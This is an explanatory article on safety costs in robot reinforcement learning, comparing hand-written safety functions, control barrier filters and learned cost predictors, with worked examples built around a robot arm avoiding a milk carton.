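# Learned safety-cost predictors and hand-written safety functions in reinforcement learning

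## Safety as a cost: the basic notions

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to get more reward. The reward measures progress on the task but tends to leave out most of what people mean by safety, so engineers often add a second number, the safety cost, which measures how unsafe each step is.

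An engineer can compute the cost with a hand-written safety function, such as a rule that returns 1 if the gripper touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the engineer can gather steps that people or a simulator have marked safe or unsafe, and train a neural network on them to predict the cost. Either way, the agent learns about danger only through the cost, so it can't learn that a hazard is dangerous if the cost never reflects it.

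### The arm, the bowl and the carton

A robot arm has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate without touching a milk carton that stands in the way. This scene follows an example in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *VLSA* introduces SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. A collision does not end a run in SafeLIBERO, so the arm can knock the carton and still deliver the bowl.

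Robot arms often complete a task but hit an obstacle along the way. *SafeDojo* (2026), which describes a method for training robot arms inside a learned simulator, reports results for a policy trained only to imitate collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target object, that policy completed the task in 52% of runs but did so without touching an obstacle in only 39%, so about a quarter of its successes involved a collision.

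### Maximise reward, within a budget of cost

The standard way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ for each step and a budget $d$, and the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

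$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. For the arm, $r_t$ could be 1 when the bowl reaches the plate, and $c_t$ could be 1 at every step when something touches the carton.

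In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave the usual reasons for keeping a separate sum for safety costs instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the penalty for touching the carton is too small, the arm learns to shove past it. If it's too large, the arm may learn nothing useful, since staying still is the surest way to avoid the penalty. Nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. A budget is easier to state because it describes an outcome. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty, even if it eventually yields a safe policy, ignores any requirement to stay safe during training.

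They also conjecture that a cost should transfer between tasks better than a reward does, because a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, reused a learned cost to train an agent with a different body. This is encouraging, though it shows transfer to a new body rather than to a new task.

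Ray and colleagues discuss a reasonable objection to the constrained formulation. Somebody still has to specify the cost and can get it wrong, so constraints may only move the specification problem from one function to another. They reply that researchers can learn costs from human feedback just as they learn rewards. The constrained formulation therefore needs a good cost function but does not include a way to obtain one.

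The budget also has the weakness that it limits only the average cost across runs. With $d = 0.2$ and no discounting, a policy that brushes the carton for one step in every fifth run meets the budget, and so does a policy that never touches it in 99 runs but leans on it for 20 steps in the hundredth. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about agents that must keep each individual request within its limit. Some formulations limit the probability of a large total cost instead, but limits on expected cost are more common.

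### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the usual method is to combine the reward $r$ and the cost $c$ into one. The agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, while a second rule adjusts the weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe training, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer fixes the fine at the start, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

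*SafeDojo* uses this update after each batch of trial runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big),$$

where $\bar c$ is the batch's average cost and 0.2 is the budget. (Its cost per run is the mean predicted contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, which stands in for the discounted sum.) Suppose the price is 0.20 and the batch comes in at an average cost of 0.50. The new price is 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.215. Had the average been 0.10, the price would have slipped to 0.195.

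Suppose that brushing past the carton earns the arm a reward of 1.00 at a cost of 0.50, while a detour earns 0.85 at no cost. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.20, brushing past is worth 1.00 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90, so the arm keeps doing it. The detour becomes the better choice once the multiplier passes 0.30, which takes seven updates like the one above. The arm exceeds its cost limit throughout those updates. If the cost function had scored the brush as 0, the multiplier would never have risen.

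### Four things that all get called "the safety function"

The immediate cost is the safety cost of a single step. Under a contact rule, it is 1 while something is touching the carton and 0 otherwise. A gripper 1 cm away and closing fast therefore has the same cost as one parked across the room, so the immediate cost gives no warning of contact.

A safety critic looks ahead. It predicts future cost, or the chance of a later violation, given an action and a policy to follow afterwards. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained one for comparison with their own method, using the rule

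$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

If the current step is a violation ($c_t = 1$), the risk $Q$ is 1. Otherwise it is the next step's risk multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. If an arm moves straight toward the carton at 1 cm per step and $\gamma = 0.95$, the risk is 0.95 one step before contact and $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60, ten steps before. For a policy that reliably steers around the carton, the risk at 10 cm would be 0. A critic's output therefore depends on both the situation and the policy, and it can become outdated when the policy changes.

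A margin function scores the present state, with positive values for safe states and negative values for failures. Signed distance to the carton is the obvious choice. The boundary is then at 0 cm, so an engineer who wants a bare touch to count as failure subtracts a small clearance. The margin carries more information than the 0-or-1 cost, but it too describes only the present. In an example from Nakamura and colleagues, a simulated arm jostled two blocks until they fell. The learned margin turned negative only at step 28, when the blocks were flat on the table. A value function computed from that margin indicates whether the best possible actions could still prevent the failure. It turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

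A control barrier function turns such a score into a limit on actions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as the states where $h(x) \ge 0$ and require

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. In words, $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, ever more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero. Let $h$ be the distance to the carton and $\alpha(h) = 10h$ per second. At 10 cm the arm may approach at up to 100 cm/s, at 1 cm at up to 10 cm/s, and at 0 cm it may not approach. If the policy proposes 30 cm/s at a distance of 1 cm, a filter built on the condition picks the permitted action closest to the proposal, here 10 cm/s. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a form for step-by-step control,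 $h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_t$. With $\eta = 0.5$, each step may use up at most half of the remaining distance.

Distance serves as both margin and barrier here, which is probably why people confuse the two. But a barrier function must also guarantee that in every state, some available action satisfies the inequality. If a heavy arm with weak brakes is 1 cm from the carton and moving at 50 cm/s, its margin of +1 looks safe, but no action can slow it in time. Plain distance is therefore not a valid barrier function for that arm.

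| Distance to carton | Immediate cost | Safety critic (arm heading straight at the carton) | Margin function | Barrier function: fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0 | 0.60 | +10 | 100 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0 | 0.95 | +1 | 10 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 cm/s |

High numbers are bad in the cost and critic columns and good in the margin column.

### What the robot policy reads and writes

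A vision-language-action policy is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("pick up the black bowl…") and outputs robot commands. OpenVLA and π0.5 are two examples. Such a policy does not receive the carton's coordinates, so all its information about the carton comes from the images.

These policies often propose several commands at once, called an action chunk. In *SafeDojo*, a chunk has eight steps of seven numbers each. Six numbers specify the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and the seventh opens or closes it. Hu and colleagues ran their simulated arm at 20 commands a second. At that rate, eight steps last 0.4 seconds. The arm can hit something in that time, so a useful cost has to score the whole chunk before the arm moves.

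A world model is a learned predictor of what a robot will observe after given actions. It is useful for safety work because a robot arm can try a reckless swing in prediction without knocking over a real carton. But the model's mistakes are then treated as real experience.

World models mostly work with latents, the internal vectors into which an encoder network compresses observations. In one experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the encoder compressed a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, about 49,000 numbers, into a latent of 544 numbers. Any information the encoder discards is unavailable to every network that uses the latent, including the cost head, the small network that predicts each step's cost.

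### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Here is an invented run of ten steps. The label records whether anything touched the carton. The score comes from an imaginary cost predictor, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a warning.

| Step | What happened | Label | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm lifts the bowl | safe | 0.05 | correct |
| 2 | Arm turns towards the plate | safe | 0.10 | correct |
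| 3 | Gripper 4 cm from the carton | safe | 0.35 | correct |
| 4 | Gripper 1 cm from the carton | safe | 0.70 | false alarm |
| 5 | Gripper hits the carton | unsafe | 0.90 | correct |
| 6 | Gripper still pressing | unsafe | 0.80 | correct |
| 7 | Arm backs away | safe | 0.20 | correct |
| 8 | Bowl's rim touches the carton | unsafe | 0.30 | miss |
| 9 | Rim pushes the carton | unsafe | 0.60 | correct |
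| 10 | Bowl rests on the plate | safe | 0.15 | correct |

A miss is an unsafe step that the predictor scores as safe, and a false alarm is a safe step that it scores as unsafe. The predictor misses one of the four unsafe steps and raises a false alarm on one of the six safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch step 8 but add a second false alarm at step 3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe step has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Four unsafe and six safe steps make 24 pairs. Steps 5 and 6 each score higher than all six safe steps, step 9 scores higher than five, and step 8 scores higher than four, so the unsafe step has the higher score in 21 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give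 1. Because the pairs mix steps from all over the table, this is a pooled AUROC, and a predictor can do well on it largely by distinguishing steps near the carton from steps far from it.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is labelled positive. The *SafeDojo* predictor outputs the probability of contact, so a false positive is a false alarm. Chirra and colleagues label safe segments 1 and unsafe ones 0, so a false positive is a missed unsafe segment, which is the more dangerous mistake.

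Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by using the terms "False Safe" and "False Unsafe". In their test with a simulated car, the image-based monitor wrongly labeled 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. A comparison monitor with access to the car's true position wrongly labeled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe. Their F1 scores, which summarize accuracy on the positive class, are nearly the same (0.984 for the first and 0.987 for the second), but the second monitor missed more than three times as many unsafe states. These F1 scores match the percentages only if "safe" is the positive class. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the image-based monitor would score about 0.95.

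### Hazard coverage and data coverage

Hazard coverage is the share of real kinds of harm that a safety function registers at all. Hu and colleagues prove that their barrier-based filter keeps the gripper assembly from hitting the carton, provided that perception is accurate and the enclosing shapes fully contain both. The proof covers only one part of the robot and one obstacle, so the forearm could still knock the carton over, as could any part of the bowl that sticks out of the enclosing shape. *WBAG* (2026) addresses this gap by extending protection to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Learned costs have the same problem if their labels are narrow. *SafeDojo* trains on contact labels and acknowledges that they capture neither the force of a contact nor how close the arm came, so a light touch is labeled the same as a hard collision.

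Data coverage is the share of situations met in use that resemble the training data. Chirra and colleagues expect their cost model to err on states it has not seen, so they ask for new human feedback mainly when the agent reaches such states. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately created a gap in coverage by training a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left, then built a safety monitor on that model. The monitor judged states unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. These errors were false alarms, but missing data can also lead a monitor to judge unsafe states safe.

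More data of the same kind fixes only one of these problems. Ten thousand extra runs with the carton in new places would improve data coverage, but if the label still records only gripper contact, a bowl of soup could spill across the table in every run and the recorded cost would still be 0.

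## Hand-written safety functions and the case for replacing them

Most formulas in hand-written safety functions are short. It is harder to get the measurements they need, such as the distance between a gripper and a carton, and to decide which hazards to write formulas for.

### Indicators, distances and thresholds

The simplest form is the indicator cost, the 0-or-1 rule described earlier for the carton. Safety Gym uses one for pillars, the fixed obstacles in some of its navigation tasks, with $c_t = 1$ whenever the robot touches a pillar.

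*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) also gives the cost used for hazards, which are round danger zones that the robot can drive through. The cost is $c_t = \max(0, R - d_t)$, where $R$ is the zone's radius and $d_t$ is the robot's distance from its centre. For a zone with a radius of 20 cm, the cost is 0.05 (in metres) when the robot is 15 cm from the centre, and zero when it is anywhere outside. This cost increases as the robot moves deeper into the zone, but like the indicator, it gives no warning before the robot enters.

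A signed distance does change as the robot approaches. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, compute one for a robot arm. They enclose the gripper in an ellipsoid that reaches 6, 12 and 11 cm from its centre along the three axes, and the obstacle in a sphere. Let $p$ be the gripper's centre, $o$ the obstacle's centre, $r_i$ the ellipsoid's reach along axis $i$, and $R$ the sphere's radius. Their signed distance is equivalent to

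$$d = \|o-p\|\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right) - R, \qquad q = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{o_i-p_i}{r_i}\right)^2}.$$

The number $q$ is 1 when the obstacle's centre lies on the ellipsoid's surface. If the obstacle is a sphere of radius 4 cm whose centre is 30 cm from the ellipsoid's centre along the gripper's narrowest axis, $q$ is 5 and the gap is 20 cm. At the same distance along the widest axis, $q$ is 2.5 and the gap is 14 cm.

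The formula measures the gap along the line between the two centres, because finding the nearest point on an ellipsoid means solving a quartic equation. This can overstate the gap but never understate it. If the obstacle's centre is 10 cm away along each of the first two axes, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 cm from that centre to the gripper's surface, while the nearest point on the surface is 5.9 cm away. This 0.7 cm error takes up most of the 1 cm safety margin that English and colleagues chose.

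A threshold list compares several measurements with separate limits and flags the step if any of them exceeds its limit. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, print one for a simulated robot that pushes a box past hazards and pillars. The robot has a radar reading for each of 16 directions, which rises from 0 at 3 m to 1 at no distance. In outline, the function is:

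```
if any hazard reading >= 0.85:  return 1   # within 0.45 m
if any pillar reading >= 0.80:  return 1   # within 0.60 m
return 0
```

A language model wrote this function, though an engineer could have written the same one. Adding a line to the function covers another hazard, as long as the robot has a sensor that can detect it.

### From camera to corrected action

A barrier filter goes further than a cost, because it changes the action. The filter that Hu and colleagues built for *VLSA*, which they named AEGIS, sits between the robot policy and the arm. At the start of a run, a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) identifies the obstacle in the camera picture, and the filter encloses the obstacle in an ellipsoid. After that, the filter solves a small optimisation problem for each action the policy proposes. In step-by-step form, the problem is

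$$\hat a_t = \arg\min_a \|a-a_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's action, $\hat a_t$ is the corrected one, and $h$ measures the separation between gripper and obstacle. The condition is the step-by-step barrier rule introduced earlier, and an action that already meets it passes through unchanged.

The vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so the ellipsoid stays where it was at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a stand-in for AEGIS that receives the obstacle's exact starting position and never updates it. They moved the obstacle in a straight line for 1.5 seconds. Across four groups of tasks, the arm collided with something in an average of 71% of runs with this filter and 76% with no filter.

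Their own filter, KNOWS, updates the obstacles continuously:

1. At the start, a segmentation network outlines every movable object in the images. Depth measurements turn each outline into a cloud of points in space, and the filter fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the cloud.
2. At each later step, the network outlines the objects again, and the filter moves each ellipsoid to the object's new centre.
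3. The filter works out which object the arm is trying to reach and removes it from the list of obstacles.
4. The filter solves the optimisation problem with one condition per remaining obstacle. If no action meets all the conditions, the arm stops.

The third step is necessary because a filter that treated the bowl as an obstacle would never let the arm pick it up. Park and colleagues use the robot policy to identify the object the arm is approaching. The policy contains many attention heads, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the output. A few of these heads respond most strongly to that object. KNOWS adds up one head's attention to each object over recent steps, divides by the area the object covers in the image, and picks the object with the highest result. If the top two results are close, it treats every object as an obstacle.

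KNOWS cut the collision rate to 27% with both moving and stationary obstacles. With stationary ones, the rate was 21% for the stand-in with exact positions and 82% for the unfiltered policy. The calculation takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second. Only the last step is a hand-written rule. The others depend on trained networks, and the filter ignores a real obstacle if the attention head confidently picks the wrong object.

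### Checking a whole action chunk

AEGIS and KNOWS correct one action at a time, so they react only when the very next action would break the condition. English and colleagues apply a barrier rule to all ten actions in a chunk from π0.5. To do this they need the gripper's position after each action, which they get from forward kinematics, the calculation of where a robot ends up from its motion commands. The commands here are gripper velocities, so the calculation is just a running sum:

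```
position = current gripper position
B_old = distance(position, obstacle) - 1 cm
for each action in the chunk:
    position = position + time_step * action.velocity
    B = distance(position, obstacle) - 1 cm
    if B < 0.1 * B_old:  correct the chunk
    B_old = B
```

Suppose the gripper starts with $B$ at 13 cm and each action moves it 2 cm straight toward the obstacle. After six actions, $B$ is 1 cm, and the seventh would cross the boundary. A filter that checks only the next action leaves the first six unchanged and shortens the seventh to 0.9 cm. The chunk check detects the violation before the arm moves, and shortening all ten actions to just under 1.3 cm prevents it.

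English and colleagues search for the correction with the smallest sum of squares, which favours many small changes over one large one. They apply it while π0.5 is still producing the chunk. The policy starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds. A correction can follow each round, so the remaining rounds can adapt the rest of the motion to it.

On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 19% of runs, AEGIS in 78% and the chunk filter in 83%. AEGIS and the chunk filter differed more in task success, which was 51% for π0.5 alone, 68% for AEGIS and 82% for the chunk filter. On long tasks, where the arm has to pass the obstacles repeatedly, the chunk filter completed 77% of runs and AEGIS 44%. The chunk filter got the obstacle positions from the simulator, so its scores leave out any errors that cameras would add.

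The chunk filter did worse on some individual tasks. In one, it avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that the ellipsoid gave the gripper too little clearance. The shortcut in the distance formula could have contributed, since it errs toward too little clearance.

### Violations under a budget of zero

In 2023, He and colleagues investigated a different weakness of hand-written costs by training two constrained algorithms in Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO (constrained policy optimisation) looks for policy updates that should stay within the cost budget. Both algorithms ended up with an average cost of about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither eliminated violations when the budget was zero, even after training had settled.

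He and colleagues trace this to the cost function. Besides giving no warning of near misses, a 0-or-1 cost gives the algorithm less and less information as training succeeds, because violations become rare. They tried several remedies:

| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of −1.0 | No violations, much less reward | Little difference |
| Charge for the distance moved toward the nearest danger | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
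| Same, with credit for moving away | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Charge 1 for any step toward danger | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
| Safety margin three times as wide | No violations, reduced reward | No violations, reduced reward |

Giving credit for moving away fails because the robot can use the credit to offset a violation. The other results show that the same formula can suit one algorithm and work very badly for another, so a good cost is hard to choose by hand.

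AutoCost therefore searches for an additional cost automatically. The candidates are neural networks with 41 parameters that take only hazard or pillar sensor readings as input. In each generation, He and colleagues trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidates, kept the five that led to the fewest violations, and altered those at random to make the next 50. Once enough candidates led to zero violations, the researchers selected the ones with the highest reward.

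The winning cost function, found by search, assigns a cost when the robot is next to a hazard as well as when it is inside one. Neither algorithm reduced this combined cost to zero, and both still exceeded their cost budget. But they did so in the strip around the hazard, so violations of the original rule fell to zero. Tripling the margin by hand worked for the same reason, but the robots got much more reward with the searched function.

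The searched function also eliminated violations when pillars replaced hazards, in a box-pushing task, and on a wheeled robot, though with somewhat lower reward. None of these settings was used in the search. On a four-legged robot, the function worked with PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO never learned to do the task with either cost function. These were all small simulated robots, and the function relies on Safety Gym's sensors.

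### Cost functions written by language models

Xue and colleagues use a language model to do the tuning. Their method, PROCO, is for training data with almost no accidents, such as data from a robot whose human operator stops it before each collision. The language model receives descriptions of the sensor readings and of what counts as unsafe, along with an instruction to err on the side of caution. It returns a function like the threshold list above.

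The program then checks that the function flags each of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. These false alarms are deliberate because they add a margin that covers states from which an accident may soon be unavoidable. If the function fails either test, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.

In the box-pushing task, the first version of the hand-written safety function flagged robots within 30 cm of a hazard or 45 cm of a pillar, which was only 2% of the safe samples. The second version increased those distances to 60 and 75 cm and flagged 40%. The third and final version used 45 and 60 cm, but Xue and colleagues don't report the percentage it flagged.

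For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.34, the first function set its threshold 5% below the limit and caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. A threshold 10% below the limit caught 99, so the language model lowered it to 15% below, again with no published detection rate. The rule matched the description of the hazard but missed cases because the robot can exceed the limit partway through a step, while its sensors report only the speed at the end.

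Catching all 100 samples would still be modest evidence that the function is reliable. A function with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing that test, and the chance is higher if the language model has already revised the function against the same samples.

The costs improved training. PROCO also trains a model of the robot's movements and uses it to generate imaginary accidents. Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with FISOR, an existing algorithm that learns from recorded data, and tested the combination on 17 simulated tasks. On a scale where 1 is the highest acceptable cost, FISOR alone had an average cost of 10.7 and was safe on none of the tasks. With PROCO, its average cost was 0.6 and it was safe on 15. Without the test-and-revise loop, the average cost was 1.45, so feedback from data matters a good deal. But adding PROCO reduced FISOR's average reward from 0.50 to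 0.14, and on several tasks the robot was safe but received almost no reward.

### The argument for replacement

The case for replacing rules with learned costs rests on four claims. The first and strongest is that some harms are hard to write as formulas. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, worked with a robot arm that lifts an open bag without spilling its contents. A formula for spilling would need the position of the contents and the shape of the bag as it folds. A person can see from the picture whether anything is on the table. Chirra and colleagues make a similar case about driving. Whether a lane change is aggressive or an overtake is risky depends on all the surrounding traffic, and people judge it differently. Even if someone wrote a complete formula, it could be too slow to compute in a detailed simulator.

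An engineer can use a substitute, such as a limit on the bag's tilt or on the distance to the car behind. This will catch many cases, but a spill from a torn bag that hangs level would get a safety cost of 0. Learning from pictures also has a drawback. People can easily say whether a picture shows a spill, but not how close the bag is to spilling. The score from a network trained on these yes-or-no labels tends to jump at the boundary, whereas a barrier filter needs a score that falls gradually, as a signed distance does. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues had to add a smoothness penalty and a wider mix of actions to the training. Their arm then completed the task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% for an earlier filter that switched abruptly between two policies.

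The second claim is that rules need object positions, which cameras provide only imperfectly. KNOWS freezes its estimate of an object's position whenever the arm blocks the view, and it never updates the shape it fitted at the start, so it still represents a toppled box as upright. English and colleagues avoid these problems by taking positions from the simulator, but they acknowledge that this gives up a main attraction of vision-language-action policies, their ability to act directly on images.

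A network that scores images doesn't need a separate position estimate, but it still needs the same information and can get it wrong. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can measure the position tracker's error and widen the safety margin to match. A learned cost combines errors of perception and judgment in a single number, which makes them harder to correct. Imperfect cameras therefore affect both approaches and are only a weak reason to prefer a network.

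Hand-written rules also cover only the hazards their writers listed. The rules in English et al., Park et al. and Hu et al. protect the gripper but not the rest of the arm. In one SafeLIBERO task, where the obstacle forces the arm's joints into an unusual bend, the chunk filter completed 70% of runs and AEGIS completed 88%. English et al. attribute the chunk filter's weak result partly to leaving out the rest of the arm.

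These omissions are easy to find by reading the function, provided the reader thinks of the missing hazard. Anyone who reads the box-pushing function, for example, can see that it uses the readings for hazards and pillars and ignores speed. A learned cost trained on narrow labels has the same gaps, and nobody can find them by reading the network's weights. So this claim is mainly an argument for recording more kinds of harm, whether the safety function is then written by hand or learned.

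Rules also allow proofs. If every step keeps at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the barrier value $B$, then after $t$ steps

$$B_t \ge (1-\eta)^t B_0 \ge 0,$$

so a system that starts safe stays safe. An ordinary trained network comes with no such guarantee. But the proof applies to an idealised gripper whose motion follows the formula exactly. In the tests by English and colleagues, about one run in six still involved a collision, even with exact obstacle positions.

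The last claim is that tuning rules by hand does not scale to many robots and tasks. AutoCost supports this claim, since several sensible formulas failed and the automatic search needed 100 training runs per generation. PROCO weakens it considerably, because in Xue and colleagues' timing test, ten rounds of writing and revision took 12 minutes and produced a function that people could still read. However, PROCO works only when the robot's observations contain the relevant quantities as numbers. Xue and colleagues say that it cannot yet handle images, because vision-language models do not write accurate enough cost functions for them and need too much computation to judge every sample directly. For a robot that relies on cameras, the practical alternative is to train a smaller network on labelled examples.

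## Where a learned cost gets its labels

A learned cost comes from a network trained on examples, and the labels marking which ones are unsafe have to come from outside that network. Their source can be a contact check in a simulator, a person watching recordings, an expert's usual behavior, or another network. Two identical networks trained on the same recordings can predict different costs for the same event if their labels came from different sources.

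### Labels from a written check

The easiest source of labels is a rule that runs inside a simulator, such as the contact check that produces the labels in *SafeDojo*. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) used two such rules. In a driving simulator, a step was unsafe if the car came within 0.2 units of another car. With a simulated robot arm, a step was unsafe if the gripper entered a fixed sphere.

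The usual loss for training on step labels is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the step is unsafe. If the gripper is touching the carton, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20.

A network trained on labels from a hand-written rule learns to imitate the rule from camera images, so exact positions are needed only during training, when the simulator supplies them. The simulator can also label millions of steps without the mistakes people make when their attention lapses. But the rule's gaps carry over to the network, so these labels don't help with harms that are hard to write as formulas.

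### One verdict for a whole run

A person may have to judge harms like spilling, but nobody can judge 20 steps a second. RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), a method from Chirra and colleagues, needs labels only for segments of a run. An evaluator watches the run and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A segment can be as long as the whole run, and the method then has to infer which steps made it unsafe.

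Multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe gives the probability that the whole segment is safe, but training on this product fails for long segments. If each of 500 steps has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the product is 0.0066. The network can then fit an "unsafe" label almost perfectly without identifying any step as unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this product directly, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

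RLSF instead copies the segment's label onto every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy. Many of these labels are wrong, since most steps in an unsafe run are harmless. For any given kind of step, the best possible classifier predicts

$$p^{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b},$$

where $d_g$ is how often that step occurs in safe segments and $d_b$ is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The cost is 1 if this number is below one half.

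Suppose an arm makes 100 runs, 60 safe and 40 unsafe. It lifts the bowl once in every run, so lifting has a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0. It passes within 4 cm of the carton in 10 safe runs and 35 unsafe ones, so passing that close has a value of 0.22 and a cost of 1, which is a false alarm. It touches the carton only in unsafe runs, so touching has a value of 0 and a cost of 1. If 60 of the runs had been unsafe, even lifting the bowl would have had a cost.

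All the errors in this example are false alarms, and Chirra and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that stays within budget on the first also does so on the second. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state, the evaluator never errs and the classifier is the best possible. A person who overlooks one touch in a 500-step run breaks the second assumption, and a real network can break the third.

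The false alarms can also persist because the policy avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so it never collects the feedback that would correct the estimate. The policy does go where the cost is too low, and the feedback it collects there reveals the error. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason agents became overly cautious when the program kept only recent feedback.

A fair test of a learned cost would change only the source of the cost and keep the robot, task and training algorithm the same. Chirra and colleagues come closest to this with a simulated four-legged robot. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train it either with the true cost or with a fixed cost learned earlier from a simpler robot on the same task. In the Circle task, the robot has to move in a circle without crossing two boundaries. In the Goal task, it has to reach targets without hitting obstacles.

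| Task | Source of the cost | Reward | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True cost | 2.69 | 0.63% of steps in violation |
| Circle | Learned cost | 2.00 | 0.18% of steps in violation |
| Goal | True cost | 1.45 | Cost 40.9, budget 40 |
| Goal | Learned cost | 1.20 | Cost 37.3, budget 40 |

Robots trained with the learned cost were slightly safer but earned 26% less reward in one task and 17% less in the other. False alarms would have this effect, at least in Circle, where each label applied to a whole run. Each reported result comes from three training runs, and the safety difference in Goal is smaller than the uncertainty in either safety figure.

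On 11 other benchmark tasks, Chirra and colleagues compared the average RLSF run with the best run that used the true cost, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage. RLSF still earned at least about 80% of that run's reward on seven of the tasks. Its safety results were less consistent. On the Circle task with a simple wheeled robot, 1.9% of steps were violations, compared with 0.4% using the true cost, so the theoretical guarantee didn't fully hold in practice.

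RLSF could learn from whole-run verdicts in only seven of the 11 tasks. In the other four, the robot touched small obstacles only briefly, so RLSF needed a label for every step. One of these tasks took nearly 8 million labels (about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each), whereas the Circle task took about 890 verdicts. The driving tests also needed step labels, because the untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. The experiments show that the labels contain enough information, but a script generated all of them from the true cost, so whether people could provide them is untested.

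### A single stop signal

Pressing a stop button gives slightly more information than a verdict on the whole run, because it marks the first unsafe moment, though not the earlier actions that led to it. Gelo and colleagues use a method called redistribution-based cost inference to spread this one label back over the run. The method works on a fixed set of recordings, so nobody has to answer further questions during training.

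They train a network that reads the run step by step and predicts whether it will end in a stop. The loss is the squared difference between the final prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction,

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1},$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, starting from 0 before the first step. The last step also receives whatever error remains.

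Suppose the arm knocks the carton on the fifth step and the predictions are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90. The first four steps get costs of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. The fifth gets the 0.05 rise in the prediction plus the remaining error of 0.10, or 0.15. The total is still 1, as it was with the stop label, but most of the cost is now on the third and fourth steps, when the collision became likely.

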